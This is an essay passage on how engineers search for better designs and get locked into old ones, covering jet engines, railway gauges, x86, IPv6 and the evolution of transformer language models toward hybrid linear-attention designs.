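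The search also depends on how well tests predict real performance. BMW explores new designs by crashing simulated cars, but still builds physical prototypes to check the results. Drug companies learned to test huge numbers of compounds on simple cell cultures, but the results often didn't match a drug's effects in patients, so the companies discovered many failures only in expensive clinical trials. Designers of large AI models have a similar problem, because theory is poor at predicting how a new design will perform at full scale.

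Theory can help engineers more than cheap trials can, because it rules out designs before anyone has to test them. In *Science as a map in technological search*, Fleming and Sorenson (2004) argue that science helps inventors find useful combinations more directly and avoid fruitless ones, and gives them a reason to continue after failures.

In the 1980s the American company Lord, like most of its competitors, was trying to make a damper with adjustable resistance using fluids that thicken in an electric field. Dave Carlson, an engineer at the company, calculated that the technology would be impractical even at its best, which small improvements to the fluid would not have revealed. Lord switched to fluids that thicken in a magnetic field, and these went into shock absorbers, earthquake dampers and an artificial leg.

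David Wong of the drug company Eli Lilly, by contrast, needed a reason to keep going. He was looking for an antidepressant among compounds related to the allergy drug Benadryl, but the group had shown no promise. He continued because he had a theory about how certain brain cells release and absorb the chemical messenger serotonin, and the work led to Prozac.

The inkjet printer is a less clear example of science-led search. The idea goes back to a paper by Lord Kelvin in 1867, and IBM, Xerox and others later spent millions on it without producing a reliable printer. The ink, the heating elements and the electrical pulse all affected each other. John Vaught, a technician at Hewlett-Packard, made the first breakthrough. His colleagues then read up on the physics of bubbles in superheated liquids, consulted friends at the California Institute of Technology, and wrote their own simulations. The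 science came after Vaught's breakthrough and turned it into a working product, even in the account given by MIT Sloan Management Review, which presents the printer as a triumph of science-led search.

### Evidence from patents

Success stories leave out the companies that did the calculation and failed anyway, so larger samples are more informative. According to an MIT Sloan Management Review article, researchers tested the landscape idea on more than 200 years of US Patent Office records, measuring an invention's importance by how often later patents cited it. The article reports, from a working paper by Fleming and Sorenson, that inventions from science-guided search were on average twice as important as those made by recombining modular parts.

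A factor of two is large, but it comes from comparing inventors who chose different methods. Companies that pay for basic science may also have better engineers or choose more promising problems, and the comparison cannot easily separate those advantages from the value of the science. A patent's value is also not proportional to its citations. Research mentioned in MIT Sloan Management Review found that a patent with 14 citations was worth 100 times as much as one with eight.

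Ganco (2017), in *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, notes that earlier tests of particular predictions of the NK model had given mixed results, and finds that the full set of predictions does not fit patent data perfectly. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain*, points out that only a minority of new technologies rely directly on science, and that the map science gives inventors is imperfect.

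The patent evidence therefore supports the modest claim that knowing why parts interact helps people find good combinations of them. It doesn't show how often engineers miss a much better design, because patents cover only designs that someone thought of.

### The first jet engines

The turbojet is a fair test of what a designer can achieve through foresight, because its inventors could start from a new design, while Dawkins's imaginary engineers had to alter a propeller engine rivet by rivet. Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, calculated that aircraft could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude. But piston engines lose power there, and propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so in 1930 he filed a patent for a turbojet. In his design, a compressor would squeeze the incoming air, burning fuel would heat it, and the hot gas would drive a turbine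 to run the compressor before leaving as a jet.

Engineers had already used most of these parts in other machines. Steam turbines had been driving electrical generators for decades. Piston engines for high-flying aircraft already used superchargers, which are pumps that force extra air into the engine. Whittle chose the same type of compressor, but he needed it to compress the air about fourfold, well beyond what superchargers of the time could do. British Thomson-Houston, a maker of steam turbines, built his first engine. When the United States decided in 1941 to copy Whittle's design, it gave the job to General Electric, which made turbosuperchargers, in which the engine's exhaust turns a turbine that drives a compressor.

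The inventors of the jet engine did not start from scratch, but they did not need a working engine at every stage. Whittle's whole design existed on paper for seven years before an engine built to it ran.

The Air Ministry asked A. A. Griffith, its leading expert on gas turbines, to assess Whittle's proposal. Griffith found a mistake in the calculations and judged the engine impractical. He had good grounds for doubt, given the compressors and alloys then available, and the ministry declined to fund the engine. The theory engineers use to identify a better design can also lead them to conclude, correctly for the moment, that nobody can build it.

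Private investors paid for the early work through Power Jets, a company Whittle and his partners set up in 1936. His engine ran in April 1937. The ministry then began contributing small sums and gave its full backing in 1939. In Germany, the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, who wanted the fastest aircraft in the world, hired the physicist Hans von Ohain and paid for his engine out of company funds. That engine powered the first turbojet flight in August 1939.

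The early jet engines were worse than piston engines in most ways an ordinary customer would care about. They burned far more fuel, and the German Jumo 004, which powered the Messerschmitt 262 fighter, lasted only about 10 to 25 hours, partly because Germany was short of the metals for heat-resistant alloys. The first American jet, the Bell P-59, flew in 1942 and was no faster than the best propeller fighters, so the air force used it mainly for training. But the Messerschmitt was about 160 kilometres an hour faster than the Allied fighters it met, and for a government at war that speed outweighed these drawbacks.

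On the design landscape, the jet engine was a distant hill that Whittle and von Ohain predicted from theory. A few rich backers, and then several governments, paid to develop it while it was still worse than existing engines. Airlines had no reason to do so. They waited until 1952, when the British airline BOAC began the first regular jet passenger service. By then, military budgets had paid for more than ten years of development.

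## Legacy architectures and the cost of changing what others depend on

A legacy architecture is an old basic design that engineers keep because they have built so much else on it. Changing the mains voltage, for example, would affect every appliance in the country, whereas fitting a jet engine changes one aircraft. A legacy architecture can outlast all the equipment that first used it. As Puffert points out, none of the gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth-century railways is still in use, yet over half of the world's railway routes keep the early gauge of 1,435 millimetres between the rails.

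### How dependence builds up

When a railway replaces worn track, the new track has to fit the existing wheels, and new wheels have to fit the existing track. Railways almost never replace both at once, so the gauge passes from one generation of equipment to the next. David used the term "technical interrelatedness" for this need for parts to match. In his typewriter story, the two parts are the keyboard and the typist's memory of it.

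When two parts of a system don't match, people usually change the one that is easier to change. In the 1890s, new mechanisms made it cheap to build a typewriter with any keyboard, while a growing number of typists knew QWERTY. Some manufacturers sold a layout called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. They began to offer QWERTY as an option, because they could alter a machine far more easily than a typist could relearn the keys. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

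In *Articulating Babel*, the philosopher of biology Wimsatt (2019) calls the same process in organisms and machines generative entrenchment. A feature is deeply entrenched when so much depends on it that almost any change causes serious problems elsewhere. Each new dependent makes a successful change less likely. The features that every cell needs to function and reproduce therefore change slowly, and biologists use differences in the rate of change to reconstruct evolutionary history. The genetic code, which Yudkowsky thought evolution could not reorganise, is an extreme case. Wimsatt's engineering examples include screw threads, which have fixed sizes within the inch and metric systems but do not fit across them. *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) claims more broadly that organisms and technologies share common design principles.

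Entrenchment still constrains evolution more than it constrains a single engineering team. If a change to a basic part works only when ten other parts change too, the matching mutations must all occur together for it to evolve, as with Yudkowsky's imaginary eye. An engineer who can list the ten parts only has to make ten more changes. But if the parts belong to ten different companies, all ten have to agree, and the engineer's position becomes more like evolution's.

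### When the cost outgrows the benefit

As an invented example, suppose a company's programs all read one shared file. A new format would take 20 days to write and would save 60 days of work in total by making the file smaller. Each program would take 2 days to convert.

| Programs that read the file | Total cost in days | Saving in days | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
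| 100 | 220 | 60 | −160 |

The new format is equally good in every row. The company should adopt it when it has five programs and keep the old one when it has a hundred, so the same proposal can be sensible in one year and wasteful ten years later. This assumes that the total saving stays fixed as the number of programs grows. If each program also saved 3 days by using the new format, the switch would be worthwhile for any number of programs. Switching would also remain worthwhile for longer if conversion took less work, for example because AI systems did some of the work on old code.

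If the programs have different owners, a switch may not happen even when it would save more than it costs overall, because the owners who bear the cost may not receive the savings, as with Britain's coal wagons.

A deadline can overcome both problems. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have been unable to tell 2000 from 1900. Wimsatt describes a massive reprogramming effort, some of it by contractors in India, and a peak in purchases of new computers. The old format had become very expensive to change, but every organisation faced the same date and would have suffered from missing it.

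### Itanium and the x86 instruction set

An instruction set is the list of basic operations a processor can perform for a program. Most personal computers have used the x86 set, which began with Intel's 8086 processor in 1978. By the 1990s its 32-bit version was becoming too limited, because a 32-bit number can label only about 4.3 billion bytes of memory.

Intel and Hewlett-Packard began work in 1994 on a new 64-bit design, which they sold from 2001 as Itanium. It relied on the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions, to decide in advance which operations could run at the same time, whereas x86 processors decide this while the program is running. The early Itanium chips could run x86 programs, but slowly. AMD, Intel's smaller rival, instead added 64-bit instructions to x86 and kept the old ones, so customers could run their existing programs at full speed and convert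 them whenever they liked. AMD released its first server chip with these instructions in 2003. Intel adopted a compatible extension in 2004 and shipped its last Itanium processors in 2021.

Itanium is a weak example of a better design losing to an established one, because compilers found less to run in parallel in ordinary programs than its designers had hoped. Keeping x86 also left engineers free to redesign nearly everything else in the processor, since most x86 chips since the mid-1990s have translated the old instructions into simpler internal operations. Extending x86 was cheaper for owners of x86 software, and nobody has shown that they would otherwise have had a much faster machine. Manufacturers chose a different instruction set, ARM, where there was little x86 software to protect, as in mobile phones.

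### Netscape starts again

Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s. By 1998 its developers found the code hard to improve, and that October they decided to replace the layout engine, the part that arranges a page on the screen, and rebuild most of the browser around the new one. Netscape had released version 4 in 1997. It skipped version 5 and released version 6, which was slow and full of faults, in November 2000. By then Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which came free with Windows, had taken most of the market.

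The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2000 that Netscape had made a disastrous mistake by rewriting its browser from scratch. Old code looks ugly, he wrote, partly because it contains years of repairs for faults that users found, and a team that throws the code away has to find those faults again. The rewrite certainly set Netscape back, with about three years between major versions. But Netscape was already losing users to a free competitor when the rewrite began, so the rewrite cannot explain the whole decline.

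The new code outlasted Netscape's market lead and became the basis of Firefox, which appeared in 2004 and at its peak had roughly a quarter to a third of the world's browser users. Keeping the old code would probably have been cheaper for Netscape, but the rewrite benefited web users by giving them a serious alternative to Internet Explorer.

Although the developers could replace all of their own code, the new browser still had to display existing web pages. Some of those pages relied on the errors of older browsers, so the developers added a "quirks mode" that imitated those errors.

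### The slow move to IPv6

Devices on the internet find each other by numerical addresses. IPv4, the version of the internet protocol on which most of the network was built, uses 32-bit addresses, so like the 32-bit processors it can label about 4.3 billion things. By 1990 engineers could see that the network's growth would use up the supply. In 1994 they settled on a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses, and published its first complete specification in December 1998.

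*The IPv6 transition* (2024), by Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains why this modest change has taken so long. The designers altered little except the length of the addresses, so IPv6 was no faster, more versatile or more secure than IPv4, and its main benefit was to avoid a future shortage of addresses. It also could not be backward compatible. A processor can support old instructions alongside new ones because each program runs on a single machine, but a message is useless unless both ends can read it.

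Every group then had a reason to wait for the others. Application developers had no use for IPv6 until operating systems supported it, operating system makers gained nothing by supporting it until internet providers carried it, and providers had no reason to carry it without applications. Huston (2025) writes in *What's going on with IPv6?* that in the early 1990s nobody could imagine a transition taking more than five years.

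Providers found another way to cope with the shortage, network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. A box at the edge of the network tracks which message belongs to which device. A provider can install NAT without anyone else's cooperation, while IPv6 is useful only when others install it too. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion IPv4 addresses. The central pool had run out in 2011, which should have forced a change, as the year 2000 deadline did, but NAT removed the urgency.

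IPv6 adoption began to grow at about that time, helped by fourth-generation mobile networks, on which operators could run both protocols at no extra cost. It rose from 0.5% of users in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. But each connection that moves to IPv6 leaves more IPv4 addresses for everyone else, which eases the old protocol's main problem. In Arthur's model, by contrast, each adopter makes the leading technology more attractive.

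On 28 March 2026, Google measured more than half of its users connecting over IPv6 for the first time, at 50.10% (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026). The share then fell back to between 45% and 50% (Jacobs, *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time, Google data shows*). APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure, 42%, because it weights each country by its number of internet users. Ford gives 73% for France, 72% for India and 10% for Spain. Among websites, W3Techs' *IPv6 popularity broken down by Ranking* finds IPv6 on 31.5% of all sites and 44.0% of the top million. A straight line through APNIC's data from 2020 to 2024 reaches 100% in late 2045, though the trend may not continue. In the United States, adoption did not grow between mid-2019 and Huston's 2024 article.

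Delaying the move to IPv6 was probably the cheaper course for many companies. APNIC argues that providers who had already paid for IPv4 equipment reasonably tried to get a return on it, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio found it cheaper to start with IPv6. Huston adds that addresses have become less important, because large companies now keep copies of popular content close to users and a single server can host many websites, telling them apart by name.

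Staying on IPv4 has drawbacks too. Buyers were paying $30 to $40 for an IPv4 address in 2024, and Amazon charges its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each one, or about $44 a year. Programs that connect two users directly have to work out what kind of NAT lies between them. One reader of Huston's 2024 article objected that address sharing had made it nearly impossible for anything but the web to work well, and had driven traffic through a few huge companies. Huston replied that he partly shared the frustration, but that nobody was in charge and the outcome was the sum of many commercial decisions. CircleID's *The Internet's Address Crisis*, a summary of his more recent work, reports his warning that NAT may not keep up with growth. Providers may each have chosen well for themselves and still left everyone with a less open network, which the adoption figures don't measure.

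### Gateways that end lock-in and gateways that prolong it

A gateway is a device or layer that lets an old and a new standard work together. In the shared-file example, a translator could let old programs read the new format. Suppose the translator takes 15 days to write and slows the programs enough to lose 10 of the 60 days saved. The company then spends 35 days and saves 50, however many programs it has. With 13 or more programs, using the translator is better than converting them all.

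But once the translator exists, converting the old programs would recover only the 10 lost days and would take 2 days per program. With more than five programs, the company will never want to finish converting them, though old programs may still disappear as people stop using them. The translator therefore ends lock-in if programmers write new programs for the new format, and prolongs it if they keep writing for the old one.

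Apple has used a gateway to leave an old design behind. When it moved its Macs to Intel processors in 2006, it supplied a translator called Rosetta, which ran programs written for the previous processors. Programs ran faster once converted for Intel, so developers had a reason to convert them, and Apple removed Rosetta in 2011. It did much the same when it began moving from Intel to its own ARM-based chips in 2020.

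Emulation, in which one computer imitates another, can also preserve the old architecture it was meant to help people leave. Wimsatt describes IBM's 709 computer of 1958, which could imitate the 704 of 1954 so that customers could keep running older software, particularly FORTRAN programs. IBM then replaced the 709's vacuum tubes with transistors and kept its logic identical. The resulting 7090 came out a year later, cost half as much, ran six times faster and had working software from the first day. Customers no longer needed vacuum tubes, but from then on they expected every new computer to run their old programs, which made the instruction set harder to change.

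Gateways between IPv4 and IPv6 have both helped and hindered the internet's move to the newer protocol. Early tunnels, which carried IPv6 messages inside IPv4 ones, worked so badly that they damaged IPv6's reputation. Connections failed 20% to 30% of the time through one type, 6to4, and about 40% of the time through another, Teredo. Large content providers such as Cloudflare now accept both protocols on behalf of websites whose own servers may use only one. This helps people on IPv6 networks reach more sites, but it also lets the owners of those sites avoid converting their servers. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of the website hosts measured can now be reached over IPv6, and that the total depends heavily on a few large platforms. A hybrid language model, which keeps some of the transformer's full-attention layers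 and replaces the rest with layers that need less computation, could likewise help or hinder a move away from full attention.

Railways show how much the size of an existing system matters when engineers want to change it. George Stephenson, the engineer of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, took its gauge, the distance between the rails, from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he had worked. A rival team for the contract had proposed 1,676 millimetres, and Puffert thinks the world's railways might have developed very differently if that team had won. Other engineers later built lines with the rails farther apart for bigger locomotives, or closer together for tight mountain curves. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use.

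Britain's Great Western Railway, which used a much wider gauge than the standard one, laid a third rail on many of its lines so that trains of both gauges could run on them. Its last broad-gauge trains ran in 1892. Most of the rolling stock on the surrounding network already used the standard gauge, so the third rail helped the Great Western join a larger system. Spain's national network has a broad gauge, and converting it was ruled out because it would have cost an estimated $5 billion. Spain has instead kept that network and, since 1992, built most of its high-speed lines to the standard gauge. Some of its trains have wheels that can move in or out to run on both.

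Many engineers would choose a wider gauge than Stephenson's if they could start again, but they do not think the gains would justify the cost of conversion. Puffert argues that this inefficiency arose mainly because early builders could not foresee that their local lines would one day form national and continental networks. On this account, railways are locked in to a gauge that is probably not the best, but changing it would still be a mistake.

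## How the transformer became the standard design and what has changed in it

Stephenson's railway gauge is nearly two centuries old and still in use. The transformer dates from 2017, and the design it displaced had been the standard for only a few years. Whether engineers are stuck with the transformer depends on what its parts do and which ones engineers have already replaced.

### Inside a transformer

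A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 61 blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

From each token's vector, the attention layer computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of every token so far, which gives one score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output for token t is Σ softmax(qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ, where i runs over the tokens so far.

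In "The dog dropped the bone because it was tired", the model has to connect "it" with the dog. If we ignore the other words and the scores for "dog", "bone" and "because" are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax function gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Most of what is then added to the vector for "it" comes from "dog". Real attention layers run many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads.

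The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the vector again. These layers usually hold a large share of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Attention and feed-forward layers both add their output to the vector they received, so every layer takes in and passes on vectors of the same size. Engineers can therefore replace one layer with a different kind without redesigning the others.

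After the last block, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, so it is 1.61 if that probability was 20% and 0.69 if it was 50%. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average penalty over a huge amount of text. The model makes about 1,000 predictions on a text of 1,000 tokens, and a transformer can compute them all at once.

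The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. An attention layer makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000. While the model is writing, it also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token.

### The design it displaced

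Before 2017, the standard design for language was the recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It has learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops.

Recurrent networks had not been the leading design for long. *Attention & Transformers*, a set of university lecture slides, gives scores on a standard test of English-to-French translation, where higher is better. Moses, a statistical system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.3. One recurrent system from 2014 scored about 17, and a stronger one reached 34.8 by combining five four-layer LSTM networks.

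Early recurrent translation systems had to compress a whole sentence into one internal state. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent network, so that it could draw on every word of the original while producing each word of the translation. The transformer kept attention and removed recurrence, as the machine-learning writer Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*.

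Researchers switched to the transformer quickly. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech who wrote a well-known guide to the design, told Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*) that it was obviously useful right away because it raised the best translation scores by a sizeable amount. ELMo, a leading language model of early 2018, still used LSTMs, but by the end of that year OpenAI had released GPT and Google had released BERT, both of which were transformers.

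Switching to the transformer also took little work. Rush recalled that between about 2014 and 2018, 500 lines of well-written code were enough for a state-of-the-art software library, so a laboratory that changed designs had little code to discard. Unlike internet providers moving to IPv6, it did not need others to change at the same time. Nor did it have to accept worse results at first, because the transformer beat the older systems on the test that translators cared about as soon as it appeared. The transformer also suited the chips of the time unusually well.

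The transformer reused an existing technique, since attention had first proved useful as an addition to recurrent networks, much as the lung in Jacob's account began as a pouch that helped a fish. Unlike evolution, the 2017 team could remove the recurrence in one step.

### What has changed since GPT-2

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, surprisingly similar in structure to DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 of 2025. He asks whether the field has made groundbreaking changes or only polished the same foundations. Rush was gloomier in 2022, when he prepared a talk on five years of transformers and concluded that nothing important in the core had changed; code from 2017 would still have looked familiar.

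The main changes since GPT-2 are these.

| Part | In GPT-2 | Newer versions | How they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A learned vector for each position | Rotary encoding | Rotates queries and keys by an angle set by position, so that scores depend on the distance between tokens |
| Keys and values | A separate set for every head | Grouped-query attention | Several heads share one set |
| | | Multi-head latent attention | Compresses keys and values for storage and expands them for use |
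| Feed-forward layer | One per block | Mixture of experts | A router picks a few out of many feed-forward layers for each token |
| Earlier tokens compared | All of them | Sliding windows | Compares only with the most recent tokens |
| | | Sparse attention | Compares only with a selected subset |
| Memory of the text | Every key and value | Linear attention and state-space layers | Fold the text into a state of fixed size |

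Engineers have also changed the non-linear function in the feed-forward layer and the way each layer rescales its numbers, mostly to make training more stable or efficient.

Most of the larger changes save memory or computation. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the dimensions of the Korean company's previous model, Solar Open 1, which has 48 layers and 64 heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers per head. The heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Its successor handles a text of about a million tokens and keeps full attention in only 12 layers. At two bytes per number, the KV cache for a text of that length would be:

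| Design | Size of the cache |
|---|---|
| 48 attention layers, a separate set for each of 64 heads | 1,650 GB |
| 48 attention layers, 8 shared sets | 206 GB |
| 12 attention layers, 8 shared sets | 52 GB |

Grouped-query attention seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but the evidence is mixed. In several ablation studies, which change one part of a model and keep the rest fixed, it did about as well as the original design. According to Raschka, it did worse in DeepSeek's own tests, while latent attention did slightly better than the original, which is probably why DeepSeek chose latent attention.

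A mixture of experts reduces the computation a model needs. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses nine for any one token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. The inactive parameters still have to be stored, but they give the model more capacity for knowledge.

Sliding windows remove the quadratic growth in comparisons only if every layer uses one. Google's Gemma 3 has one full-attention layer for every five windowed layers, which compare each token only with the latest 1,024. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a full layer makes about 5 billion comparisons and a windowed one about 100 million. Each group of six layers therefore makes about 18% as many comparisons as six full layers would, and its one full layer makes nine-tenths of the group's total.

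Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation needed for full attention must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. If the conjecture is true, engineers who want to process long texts with much less computation have to replace full attention with an operation that computes something else.

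### How linear attention forgets

Without softmax, the layer can do its sums in a different order. It multiplies each value by its key, keeps a running total of the products, then multiplies that total by the query. The total is the layer's state, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The layer can discard the separate keys and values.

In a small example, each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. The layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under (0, 1), so the state is (5, 2), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly 5. The layer then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which adds (6, 8) and makes the state (11, 10). The query (1, 0) now returns 11 instead of 5 because the new key overlaps the old one, and a state of two numbers can hold only two separate entries.

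Newer versions use the delta rule, in which the layer first computes what the state already returns for the new key, here 4.6, and adds only the difference between that and the new value. The state becomes (8.24, 6.32), so the query (1, 0) returns 8.24, which is still wrong but closer to the correct value, 5. Full attention stores all three entries separately, which takes more memory.

State-space layers, such as Mamba-2, the best-known recent kind, also carry a fixed-size state. Their update rules come from the mathematics of dynamical systems. In their survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) point out that neither kind of layer can retrieve individual past tokens, and that the two categories overlap.

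### The hybrids of 2025 and 2026

A hybrid mostly uses such layers to move information between tokens and keeps full attention in a few. Raschka gives the layer counts for most of the models below, and Upstage gives them for Solar Open 2. The table leaves out 23 of the 52 layers in Nemotron 3 Nano and 40 layers in Nemotron 3 Super because they are mixture-of-experts layers, which do not move information between tokens.

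| Model | Maker | Fixed-state layers | Full-attention layers | Share with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Alibaba | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Ling 2.5 | Ant Group | 7 for every 1 | 1 for every 7 | 12.5% |
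| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 36 | 12 | 25% |

Rival companies arrived at similar proportions within about a year. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) dates Qwen3.5 to 15 February and Ling 2.5 to the next day.

Solar Open 2 has no position encoding. Its linear-attention layers process tokens in order, so their state already reflects the order. Upstage also let those layers reverse the sign of what they have stored, whereas in the usual version stored information can only persist or fade. Reversing the sign lets a layer track, for example, whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, by flipping the sign each time it reads a one. Layers of this kind provably cannot track this without sign reversal.

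The design supports texts of about a million tokens, eight times as many as its predecessor. At that length, each full-attention layer makes 64 times as many comparisons. Although the hybrid has only a quarter as many of these layers, their total still rises 16-fold and continues to grow with the square of the text's length.

Upstage compared the old and new designs on models of 10 billion parameters. With the linear layers and no position encoding, a model needed about 83% as much text as the old design to reach a given training quality. Three smaller changes each saved 1% to 3%. The finished design reached 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after 210 billion tokens, while the old one needed 671 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the corresponding figures were 210 billion for the new design and 377 billion for the old.

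These are the company's own tests at a twenty-fifth of the final size, and the gain ranges from modest to threefold depending on the measure. They do suggest that the hybrid does more than save computation, since at that size it also learned faster. The evidence for most other hybrids is weaker. Ant Group reports that Ling 2.5 runs 3.5 times as fast as Moonshot's Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens, but Raschka notes that this compares two complete systems, so it cannot isolate the effect of the attention design.

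DeepSeek-V4 instead uses compressed and sparse forms of attention, with no fixed-state layers, according to Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a count over the 138 model cards in his online gallery. Grouped-query attention appears on 96 of the cards and latent attention on 36. Only four models, including GPT-2 itself, still use GPT-2's original arrangement as their main mechanism. Thirty-one combine full or compressed attention with fixed-state layers, and one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention.

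About 22% of the cards are hybrids. The gallery counts individual releases rather than model families, and Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron series account for 12 of the 31 hybrids. It is also one writer's selection, so it is better evidence of what designers are trying than of what people use.

None of these counts covers the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their full designs. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the model as "Transformer-style" and gave no further details of the architecture. In their inventory of 59 releases from 14 model families, Tan and colleagues marked such cases as undisclosed.

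### When a hybrid stops being a transformer

Upstage calls Solar Open 2 a Transformer, although three-quarters of its attention layers are linear. The Manifold prediction market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers, including linear ones, do most of the mixing, meaning the movement of information between tokens. A stricter rule would require full attention to do most of the mixing, and a looser one would accept any model that keeps some.

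| Model | Keeps some full attention | Most mixing by attention, linear included | Most mixing by full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Solar Open 2, Qwen3-Next | yes | yes | no |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | yes | no | no |
| xLSTM 7B | no | no | no |

Manifold's rule puts Solar Open 2 and Nemotron 3 Nano in different categories, although their layers do much the same job. Both models store information about the text in a fixed-size state and use a few full-attention layers for exact recall. The rule depends on where the mathematics came from, so a reader who cares about what a model can do has little reason to adopt it.

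In 2022 Rush made a bet with Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, and its outcome depends on what counts as a transformer. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle is betting that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side because he had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to back the idea that a small laboratory could produce something radically new.

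Within months, he told Potts that he expected to lose. He said that very large models take years to plan, so their builders avoid major changes even if a better design exists.

The bet is still open, with less than three months to run. Manifold's traders put Frankle's side at 64% in April 2026, while Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. The two questions are nearly the same, and the difference in dates probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Part of it may come from uncertainty about what counts as "Transformer-like". One Manifold trader reported Rush's view that a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked about Jamba, which mixes Mamba and attention layers, but there is no ruling from Rush or Frankle on the page.

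If any model that keeps some attention counts as a transformer, Frankle has almost certainly won the bet, since nearly every published design does. If hybrids do not count, he could lose to one. If a closed model leads on most benchmarks on the day the bet is settled, the two bettors may have to decide the result without knowing how that model works.

### Refined, or replaced from within

Rush's optimism looks better founded than his bet. He had Albert Gu's work on S4 in mind, and Gu went on to develop Mamba with Tri Dao. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models now use Mamba-2 for most of the mixing of information between tokens, while keeping the transformer's overall structure.

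The transformer's basic structure has changed little since GPT-2. Designers still stack blocks, add each layer's output to its input, include feed-forward layers and train models to predict the next token. Outside attention, the changes have been refinements, the largest being the mixture of experts. In hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, however, attention again assists a recurrent network, as it did in 2014. The new recurrent layers differ from LSTMs mainly in that they can process a long text in parallel during training.

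Companies got there in small steps. Alibaba tried its pattern of three linear layers to one full layer in Qwen3-Next before using it in the main Qwen series. Moonshot tried Kimi Linear, and its later Kimi K3 also has fixed-state layers. Because every layer takes and returns vectors of the same size, each step produced a working model, unlike the steps in Dawkins's example of engineers changing a propeller engine rivet by rivet. In NK model terms, the layers depend on each other weakly enough for designers to improve one kind at a time.

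The changes have not all gone in one direction. MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved to a hybrid and then back to full attention. Mistral used sliding windows in earlier models and appears to have dropped them in Mistral Small 3.1. The gallery lists fixed-state layers for GLM-5.3-Flash but none for GLM-5.4. Companies that move back and forth like this are still searching for better designs, which is hard to reconcile with a strict lock-in to the 2017 design.

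Designers of open models are gradually replacing some of the full attention in a sizeable minority of releases and refining it in the others, but they have not removed it. Tan and colleagues found that direct retrieval of stored tokens persists among the 11 strong open models they compared. Upstage keeps 12 full-attention layers for exact recall, which a fixed-size state cannot provide, so the attention that remains in hybrids seems more useful than left over.

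## Chips, software and research attention that favour the standard design

Designers of hybrid models keep some full attention because it is useful, but they measure its usefulness on chips and software that engineers have spent years tuning for transformers. A design that does badly on them may be a poor idea, or a good idea that doesn't suit them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named this problem and said an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

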